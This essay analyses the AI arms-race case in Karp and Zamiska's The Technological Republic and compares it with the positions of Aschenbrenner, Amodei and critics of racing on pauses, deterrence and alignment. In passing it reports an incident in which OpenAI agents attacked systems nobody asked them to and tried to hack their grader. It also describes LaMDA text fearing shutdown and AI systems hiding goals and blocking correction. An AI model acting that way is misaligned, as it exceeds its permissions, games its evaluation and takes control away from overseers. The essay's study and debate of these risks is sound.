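# The AI arms-race argument of The Technological Republic and the debate over AI safety

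## What the book says about AI, its dangers and calls for a pause

*The Technological Republic*, published in February 2025, is a book about software, national defence and American culture. Alexander Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, wrote it with Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. They argue that the United States and its allies are in an arms race over military artificial intelligence, and that the democracies cannot stop because their rivals will not. In this arms-race framing, AI development is a contest between states, and whoever stops or slows gives a rival the advantage. Many researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, dispute that picture. Some of them want a pause, in which one developer, one country or many would stop training more capable AI systems.

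Palantir, which Karp co-founded in 2003, builds software and AI tools for defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries, and for commercial firms. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Karp (2023) wrote that those agencies use its software for target selection, mission planning and satellite reconnaissance, among other things, and that the company "has a stake in this debate". Karp has a doctorate in social theory, and his co-author, Zamiska, has a law degree. Most of their book's case about AI appears in chapters 2 to 4, out of eighteen. Much of the rest deals with what they see as a loss of shared belief in America, and with how Palantir organises its work.

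The book's urgency comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Karp and Zamiska write in their opening chapter that these models point for the first time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a computing intellect that could rival the human mind in abstract reasoning and problem-solving. Their definition is close to the usual one, an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Safety researchers also discuss superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, but the word does not appear in chapters 2 to 4 or in the index.

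### Powerful models, and a halt rejected

Chapter 2 begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer and the building of the atomic bomb. Karp and Zamiska see a similar choice in computing. Society can rein in or even halt the most advanced AI, or it can allow "more unfettered experimentation" and accept that the results may matter to world politics as much as nuclear arms did.

Karp and Zamiska do not play down what AI can do. Their main evidence is a set of tests that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would stand. Earlier models had failed. GPT-4 put the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap, point upwards. Models have improved so much since then that the example now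 mainly shows what impressed people at the time. Karp and Zamiska add that nobody, including the people who build such models, can say clearly how or why they work, and they expect the puzzle to deepen once engineers put language models into robots.

The Technological Republic then discusses for several pages whether a language model could be conscious. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which the company's LaMDA model produced text describing a deep fear of being turned off. Google fired him. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter have dismissed the output of such models as imitation or worse. The book does not settle the question, but it warns against "a certain chauvinism" in favour of the human mind.

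*The Technological Republic* then turns to the calls for caution. An open letter of March 2023 asked developers for a six-month pause and drew more than 33,000 signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk of human extinction from AI, predicted in *Time* that if anyone builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone will die soon afterwards. The columnist Peggy Noonan wanted a longer moratorium. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI overwhelming and eliminating humanity at 15 per cent.

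The Technological Republic first answers that similar predictions have all proved premature so far. In 1957 the social scientist Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work that a man can do. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended.

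This is a weak reply to Yudkowsky. Simon and Good were forecasting when machines would reach certain abilities, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what would happen if they did. Simon's chess forecast was also not entirely wrong, since a computer did defeat the world champion in a match, thirty years after his deadline. Karp and Zamiska describe Good's machine as one that could "rival the human intellect", but Good defined it as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, now called superintelligence. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The chapter omits that proviso, the part of Good's paper most relevant to the present dispute.

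The Technological Republic says the risks of continuing to develop AI "have never been more significant", but calls the suggestion to halt "misguided". In chapter 2, the authors support this judgment mostly with remarks about the people who want a halt. They suspect that some of these people distrust the public's ability to weigh risks against rewards. They also argue that the sudden caution of Silicon Valley's elites deserves scepticism, because those elites used to present software as humanity's salvation. The only reason that concerns consequences is that a pause would delay research of great value to the military and to medicine.

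Much of this passage comes from Karp's 2023 essay, often word for word, but the book acknowledges more danger. In the essay, Karp called the worries about AI "not unjustified" before rejecting a halt. He wrote that "some argue" that advanced AI may threaten or someday supersede humanity. The book drops "some argue" and states the possibility in the authors' own voice. The essay already warned that joining weapons systems to increasingly autonomous AI software brings risks. The book adds that these risks are magnified by the possibility that such programs might develop "a form of self-awareness ..." It still rejects a halt, which suggests that this position never rested on an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

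### Rivals who will not wait

Karp and Zamiska give the basis for their argument in chapter 3. They write that America's adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates" about the merits of military technology, and that any hesitation over military AI "will be punished".

The book gives two main examples. The first is facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests algorithms from around the world, and tests the best ones on photographs of identical twins. In 2024 three of the top six companies were Chinese. One was CloudWalk, which the US Treasury had accused in 2021 of supplying the Chinese government with software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs. The second is a swarm of small drones that researchers at Zhejiang University flew through a dense bamboo forest in 2022. The drones coordinated among themselves as they followed a moving object. The researchers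 mentioned no military use, but a US Air Force study concluded the next year that the Chinese military was pursuing drone swarms for large-scale combat.

These cases show that China is good at some AI with military uses and wants more of it, but they have little bearing on a pause. The open letter of March 2023 called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have covered a face-matching algorithm or the flight software of a small drone. Both China and the United States could have continued working on these during such a pause. The chapter has no evidence on whether Beijing would use a pause to overtake American developers in general-purpose AI, or might agree to one of its own.

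The authors offer a view of authoritarian rulers instead of evidence. They argue that such rulers resemble company founders because their fortunes, and perhaps their lives, depend on staying in charge. Chapter 4 applies this to Xi Jinping, who spent part of his youth in a cave in a poor village during the upheavals under Mao. In the authors' account, he learned there that hard power is necessary for survival. The portrait is plausible, but a ruler who fears losing control above all has some reason to fear an AI system he cannot control, and the authors do not consider what might follow from that.

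Karp and Zamiska are most troubled by hesitation at home. In 2018 more than three thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse reconnaissance imagery with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The following year Microsoft employees objected to supplying headsets to the army. Karp and Zamiska treat this reluctance and the calls for a pause as symptoms of the same complacency, though the two are quite different. An engineer who refuses to work for the Marines may be happy to train the largest model in the world, and someone who wants such training to stop may not object to defence contracts. Even a good argument against refusing military work therefore does little to weaken the case for a pause.

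### Software as the new deterrent

The chapter also introduces deterrence, the theory behind all of Part I. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose too much. The authors take their version from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". A state that wants peace must therefore be able to do harm, and its opponents must expect it to do so if they attack.

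Chapter 4 applies this to AI through a comparison with nuclear weapons. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and the great powers have not fought one another directly on the scale of the world wars. Karp and Zamiska admit that it would be unreasonable to give the bomb all or even most of the credit, and they mention the spread of democracy and trade. They also admit that the management of nuclear weapons came close to catastrophe dozens of times. Still, they believe that American military supremacy helped keep the peace, and that its form is now changing. Throughout the twentieth century, software supported the hardware by steering missiles and managing fuel. Now AI analyses the data and recommends targets, and drones act on the recommendations. They contrast this with the F-35 fighter, a programme with an estimated total cost of $2 trillion and a service life that runs to 2088.

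The Technological Republic argues that the American defence budget has not caught up with AI. For 2024 the Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for AI capabilities, or 0.2 per cent of a proposed national defence budget of $886 billion. That share reflects the Pentagon's priorities more than the country's strength in AI, most of which lies in private companies. OpenAI alone, the book notes, has invested billions of dollars in language models. Part of the book's complaint is that the military lacks access to this strength.

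They then argue that a weapon in the hands of an ethical society deters only if it is "far more powerful" than that of an adversary who would not hesitate to kill the innocent. Their reasoning is terse, but it can be spelled out with a simple model. Suppose an attacker holds back when p × D is greater than the gain from attacking, where D is the damage the defender could do and p is the probability that it would do it. Scruples lower p, so if the attacker thinks a scrupulous state is half as likely to strike, that state must be able to do twice the damage to deter equally well.

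This argument is sound up to a point, but only one side can be superior, and the argument gives the other side no reason to accept second place. It also fits poorly with the long peace that *The Technological Republic* cites. For much of that time, the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal means of destroying each other, and many strategists thought this equality kept both careful.

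Karp and Zamiska propose a "new Manhattan Project" through which the United States and its allies would retain "exclusive control" over the most sophisticated AI for the battlefield: targeting systems, drone swarms and eventually robots. The original project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. Their proposal concerns weapons, unlike the state programme to build superintelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024. They conclude that autonomous weapons are coming in any case and that the open question is "who will build them and for what purpose". When they adapted the chapter for the online newspaper *The Free Press*, they replaced this question with a blunter choice, that America either does what it takes to preserve peace or will "be left utterly exposed".

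### Guardrails on integration

The Technological Republic rejects a halt, but not all regulation. In his 2023 essay, Karp asked for a technical architecture and a "regulatory framework" to build "moats and guardrails" around the ability of AI programs to connect autonomously with other systems, such as electrical grids, defence and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He also wanted systems that let human operators and algorithms work together more smoothly, so that the machine stays "subordinate to its creator". Chapter 2 of the book repeats the passage almost unchanged.

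Rules of this sort govern what an AI system may access. A model might advise a grid operator to shut down a substation, while a rule or a physical barrier keeps it from doing so itself. This approach targets the places where a failure would do the most damage. It also offers some protection even if nobody understands the model, because a system without access can do less harm.

The proposal does not cover the training of more capable models, testing before release, the protection of models against theft, or the misuse of chatbots that aren't connected to any grid. Chapters 2 to 4 name no agency to enforce the rules, give no threshold at which they would apply, and do not mention international agreement.

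The book includes defence networks among the systems to fence off, which is in tension with the rest of Part I. Two chapters later, software is "at the helm" of the armed forces and swarms of drones find and kill their targets. Perhaps the authors mean that a person approves each strike, or each mission, but they do not say which, and the answer determines how effective the guardrail would be. By their own logic, if rivals punish hesitation, they will presumably also punish a rule that makes an American weapon wait for a human decision when a Chinese one does not. The authors could reply that commanders have no use for weapons they cannot trust, so good controls are an advantage in war. That is a reasonable answer, but it would apply equally to some of the safety measures they dismiss.

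### The dangers they name and those they pass over

Karp and Zamiska acknowledge some dangers of AI. It can enable lethal weapons, including Palantir's, and may act autonomously inside systems on which a country depends. Its workings are opaque. They also worry about how machines that write good novels will affect humanity's sense of itself, a threat they say "cannot be overstated". Their greatest fear is that an adversary will have better weapons. In nearly all of these cases, the harm comes from people who use AI badly or rely on it too much.

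Safety researchers tend to focus instead on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern model on examples and rewards rather than writing out its goals, so it may acquire aims that differ from the intended ones and still behave well in tests. Such aims are a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligent one they could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system because it is better than they are at anticipating and blocking their attempts. On this view, it matters less which country builds such a system first, because the builder could not control it either.

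The book touches on this worry twice, in the remark about "self-awareness and intent" and in the wish to keep the machine subordinate, but develops neither. The index has no entry for alignment, safety, regulation or a pause, and none for Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, the two best-known AI scientists to have warned of losing control. The book quotes only Yudkowsky's prediction and omits his argument for it. It also frames the matter as one of consciousness, which is misleading, because a system with no inner life could pursue the wrong goal very competently. Yudkowsky says in the same *Time* essay that the danger does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

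This gap affects the central argument. Speed is the obvious response if the worst outcome is a rival with better weapons. But if a badly aligned superintelligence is a serious possibility, speed raises that risk while lowering the risk of falling behind a rival, and Karp and Zamiska never compare the two.

### Palantir's leaders since publication

The company published a 22-point summary of the book in April 2026, and its leaders have since used the book's argument against particular opponents. In July 2026 Karp warned against European-style regulation of AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems built solely for military purposes. Among many other provisions, it sets requirements for AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, which are similar to the guardrails Karp requested in his 2023 essay. His warning is easier to reconcile with the essay if he meant the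 rest of the Act, which also places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

In September 2026 Karp said that falling behind is the greater danger. This claim compares two risks, whereas the book had only set a danger against an imperative. Defending it would require some estimate of how likely a loss of control is, how likely a rival is to pull ahead, and how bad each would be.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, attacked effective altruists in the same month. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and its donors have funded a large share of AI safety research. Karp and Zamiska had already criticized the movement in chapter 18 of the book, but for a thin utilitarianism that in their view let Silicon Valley avoid harder questions about national identity and the good life. They do not mention its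 work on AI, so a reader could accept the chapter's argument and still think effective altruists are right about alignment.

Karp has also said that he would favour a full pause if there were no adversaries, which goes further than anything in the book. He thereby concedes that the technology is dangerous enough to justify stopping, which is most of what advocates of a pause want to establish. His remark also implies that the reasons he and Zamiska gave in chapter 2, the lost medical research and the elites' distrust of the public, cannot be decisive, because they would apply in a world without rivals too. The remaining argument against a pause depends on the factual claim that adversaries would carry on if America stopped. It fails if they would stop as well and each side could check that the other had done so.

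## Aschenbrenner and Amodei: two other arguments for keeping a lead over China

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei share Karp's premise that China would continue if America stopped, but they fear AI itself far more than Karp and Zamiska do. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent systems, and Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Both want the United States and its allies to keep a lead over China, and both would give up part of that lead for safety.

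### Aschenbrenner's race to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He notes that the computing power used to train AI models had been growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. If this continued, he thought AGI was plausible by 2027. Such systems could then do AI research themselves, and millions of copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. AI would then pass quickly from human level to superintelligence.

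He expects this to decide who dominates militarily. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Superintelligent researchers could fit decades of weapons development into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI might be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably even let a country find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

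That last claim is hard to reconcile with the deterrence that Karp and Zamiska want. Aschenbrenner describes weapons that would remove the other side's ability to retaliate, and a state that expects to lose that ability has a strong reason to strike while it still can. He acknowledges this in a footnote, where he expects a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead.

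In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be at best level with those of second-tier American labs, but he saw a clear path for China to catch up through construction and theft. Chinese manufacturers could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as total US capacity. He credits at least half of AI progress to algorithms, and he expected the West's advantage in them to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought the central ideas could be explained in a one-hour call, and that security at the American labs was too weak to keep them from Chinese spies. The spies might also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and then China would not need to train its own. If he is right about security, speed alone does little to preserve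 the American lead, because China could soon obtain whatever a badly guarded lab discovers.

This is one reason he expects the state to take over. In *The Project*, the chapter that follows, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and it need not mean nationalisation. The labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, while a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. He also thinks a government project is the least bad option, because a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage and no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He fears regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week.

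### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner thinks aligning superintelligence is a solvable but unsolved problem, and that a rapid run-up to superintelligence could easily go wrong. The leading country might need to wait six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and it can do so only if it is far enough ahead.

On this reasoning, the time available for caution is the leader's lead minus the smallest margin it must keep in order not to lose the race. If the lead is two years and the margin is six months, the leader has eighteen months to use for caution. If the lead is only two months, it has none, and Aschenbrenner expects that both sides would then race on regardless of the risk. But nobody knows how large the margin must be, and the leader may also misjudge its lead, particularly if it cannot tell what its rival has stolen. When a mistake could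 mean permanent defeat, a government may well decide to use no time for caution, however large its lead really is.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" on similar grounds. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much from a crash programme to build more. With superintelligence, a few months of secret work might bring dominance, so the temptation to cheat would be too strong. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

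He has since backed his forecasts with money, and Fortune (2025) profiled him as the manager of a $1.5 billion hedge fund that invests in AI. The forecasts have had mixed success. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have run counter to the tighter security he expected.

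### Amodei's entente

Amodei set out his strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for health, prosperity and peace. He avoids the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

In his proposed entente, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for such systems, scale them up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use its advantage to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete.

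Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China when the race is nearly over, whereas Amodei would use his to help win it. Under both plans, China's leaders would have to accept second place in return for material benefits. That is a lot to ask of rulers who put their own survival first, and Amodei asks for more, because promoting democracy directly threatens one-party rule.

Amodei also defends the lead on safety grounds. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems are safe. If the two countries were level, he said, America would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it. He added that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. Export controls matter so much to him because they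 could give America a lead without requiring it to speed up.

### From a buffer to a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, still called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or slow it substantially. If every company in the democracies agreed to stop, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. His argument up to this point resembles Karp's, but he then proposed to slow China alone, by refusing to sell it chips, chip-making tools or datacentres. China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and he thought that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years. This would give the democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully, with their own companies bound by common legal rules.

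In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) asked the democracies to slow down as well. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

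Neither reason concerns China. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, noted the contrast with January, when Amodei had held that autocracies would carry on without restraint if the democracies slowed. His estimate of the danger from AI itself had changed. He was now weighing that danger against the danger of losing ground to a rival, a comparison missing from *The Technological Republic*.

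His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

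Amodei did not soften his position on chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to datacentres outside China. Beijing's hostile reply is easy to understand, because if China slowed down while the controls stayed in place, it would be agreeing to remain behind. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits that it can check, but Amodei wants to keep them during the talks.

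Amodei kept to this combination on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described his aim as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backed three bills and thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

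Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take longer, and outsiders would check how they used the time. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under that limit, a company that had trained a significantly better model would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one.

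### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed a model. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he would extend the delay if necessary. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on improving later models.

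Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, though America as a whole loses that much only if its other companies wait too.

The effect on dangerous capabilities looks far smaller. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The 14-day rule could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. In that case, the group expects full automation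 of that research to come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

These are medians of wide distributions, and they measure only time. The delay does almost nothing to slow AI down, but Anthropic's stated purpose was better security and alignment, and the delay could be worthwhile if it achieves either.

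### A deterrent or a reserve of time

| | Karp and Zamiska | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the race is for | Military software, such as targeting systems and drone swarms | Superintelligence | "Powerful AI", beyond Nobel Prize level in most fields |
| Main danger | A rival with better weapons | Dictatorship armed with superintelligence, or self-destruction in a close race | AI-enabled autocracy, loss of control and misuse |
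| Role of the state | Sponsor of a "new Manhattan Project" for weapons | In charge of building AGI | Regulator at home, keeper of export controls, member of a coalition |
| Use of the lead | Deterring attack | Military dominance, and time for alignment | Containing autocracies, and time to build carefully |
| View of a pause | Misguided | Treaty "fanciful", but the leader may need to delay | Infeasible and undesirable, but a slower pace is necessary |

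All three positions include military superiority and differ only in degree on that point. They differ much more on what America should do with a lead once it has one. For Karp and Zamiska, the lead is a deterrent, which works only as long as America keeps it, so they have no reason ever to slow down and count every month of delay as a loss. For Aschenbrenner and Amodei, a lead is partly meant to give America time to slow down and work on alignment, so the right speed depends on how large the lead is and how far alignment has progressed. They can therefore ask for both tighter chip controls and more caution at home without contradicting themselves.

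Their position is also easier to test. They argue that a lead can be used to improve safety, so readers can check how much of its lead the leader has given up and what it got in return. Anthropic's delay is a small first example.

All three have money at stake. Karp sells software to armed forces, Aschenbrenner invests in AI, and Amodei runs a company that, according to Lotz, went public less than two weeks before the November essay. Export controls on China do little harm to Anthropic's business and may hold back its competitors. The six-week delay carried a commercial risk, so it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than support for export controls.

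### Who may limit military use

Amodei wants to arm the democracies but would limit what their governments may do with AI. In January he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He found fully autonomous weapons a harder case because they can help defend a democracy, as drones have in Ukraine. His main fear about such weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

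Those limits soon led to a conflict with the Pentagon. Anthropic was already a supplier to the Pentagon, and since late 2024 Palantir had helped bring Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) traces the dispute to two assurances Anthropic wanted: that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic a three-day ultimatum. When the company kept its conditions, he designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

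In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

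Karp had a view on who should set such limits before this dispute. In a 2019 *Washington Post* article, written after Google left Project Maven, he argued that technology executives should not make policy and that the political and judicial system should decide these questions. The complaint about Google's engineers in *The Technological Republic* follows the same reasoning. Aschenbrenner would probably agree with Karp, although he starts from Amodei's fears. He writes that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon there is, it needs the chain of command that already governs the armed forces, including its courts and its generals who refuse illegal orders.

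Amodei does not claim that companies should have the last word either. He would support new civil-liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, because he doubts that lawmakers foresaw what AI makes possible. A government could, for example, record every conversation in public places and use AI to work out who is loyal. The dispute is about what a supplier may do until such laws exist. Karp's principle gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else when it dislikes a supplier's terms, but does not obviously justify labeling that supplier a security risk. Fighting a leading American AI company could also make it harder for America to stay ahead of China.

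## The case for coordination, a slower pace or a pause

Few opponents of an AI race answer Karp and Zamiska by name. Reviewers of *The Technological Republic* do, but they write more about Palantir than about whether a pause would let China win. The fullest arguments against racing are replies to Aschenbrenner, Amodei or American policy in general, and some were published before the book.

### Palantir's stake in the argument

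In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026) dismisses the book as "little more than a recruitment brochure" for a defence company. Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, thinks Palantir wants to be the leading weapons manufacturer of the coming century and expects that business to run on software and AI. On this reading, the book is a request for government money. He notes that Palantir's shares were trading at more than 230 times earnings and compares them to a meme stock.

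American Affairs, a policy journal, complains that the book is not a sober forecast of technological trends. This criticism especially weakens the arms-race argument, which depends on a forecast that rivals will keep developing AI whatever America does. *Book Review* (2026), a scholarly review essay, examines what the authors leave unsaid about the book's own place in the world, and credits them with drawing public attention to the militarisation of engineering.

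Karp had already disclosed Palantir's stake in his 2023 essay. The disclosure is a reason to read him carefully, but it does not replace the missing evidence about Beijing. The conflict of interest is also a better reason to distrust the book on defence budgets than on a pause. Palantir would gain directly if the Pentagon spent more on software. But it has relied on models from other developers, Anthropic among them, so a pause in training that left existing models in use would probably cost Palantir less than it would cost those developers.

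### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023. In October 2024 he responded to Amodei's proposed entente in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas the contest to build AGI is a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and he argued that an entente that scales quickly would push China to scale quickly too, with both sides cutting corners on safety.

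Tegmark defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, was saying that existing models already met this standard. If Hodak is right, the first AGI did not end the race in the way Tegmark feared. Tegmark's argument is stronger when applied to superintelligence.

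The usual reply is that an uncontrollable Chinese system would be just as deadly to Americans as an American one, so nobody is saved if only America stops. That is true, but it justifies racing only if an American system is more likely to stay under control. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30 per cent if a careful American company finishes first and 50 per cent if a hurried Chinese one does. Racing then looks sensible. But if a close race makes the American company hurry too, and its risk rises to 50 per cent, finishing first no longer makes anyone safer.

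Some may still fear that China would keep control of its system and use it to dominate everyone else. Someone who thinks lasting autocracy is much more likely than loss of control could reasonably accept a good deal of risk to prevent autocracy. Tegmark's essay offers little argument against this view, because he treats loss of control as the default outcome.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. Aschenbrenner himself concedes that there would be an incentive to strike early. A government that could overpower any foreign army could presumably also overpower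 its own citizens.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too. In an example with invented numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to America, racing while China holds back is worth 6, a race between both is worth 2, and holding back while China races is worth 0. If q is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 6q + 2(1 − q), so America should hold back when q is above one third. If racing alone were worth 12, America should race at any value of q. In Tegmark's suicide race, the opposite extreme, every outcome that involves a race is worth nothing, so even a small chance of cooperation favours restraint.

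A state that arms in self-defence can look aggressive to its neighbour, which then arms in turn. Karp and Zamiska write as though this pattern, known as the security dilemma, did not exist. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring it, and compares his entente to the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. The article also argues that America should judge a country by whether it is aggressive abroad, not by whether it is autocratic at home. That is a fair challenge to the book too, which infers much about China's conduct from its ruler's character. The article's claim that China is more trustworthy than the United States is harder to accept, because Beijing has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more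 likely to end in war.

Other critics doubt that victory is worth so much. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what America would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If it then stood by while China caught up, it would have gained little, so anyone who wants a race should explain how it ends. Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead to dominate militarily and then offering China terms. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could dominate the losers completely. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War as a precedent, but superior technology has often failed to decide wars that a country fights with only part of its strength. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 after twenty years, although it was far ahead of the Taliban in every kind of weapon.

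### Weapons that obey their owners

Karp and Zamiska base their case on nuclear deterrence, but the comparison fails if people cannot control the AI. Schelling's power to hurt is useful in bargaining because its owner can also refrain from hurting. A state that threatens to strike an attacker also promises to leave everyone else alone. It can carry out the threat and keep the promise with nuclear missiles, because they stay in their silos until someone launches them. The builder of an uncontrollable superintelligence can guarantee neither, because the system might not act when its owner wanted it to, or might do terrible harm to a rival who had done nothing. The rival would therefore gain no safety by behaving well.

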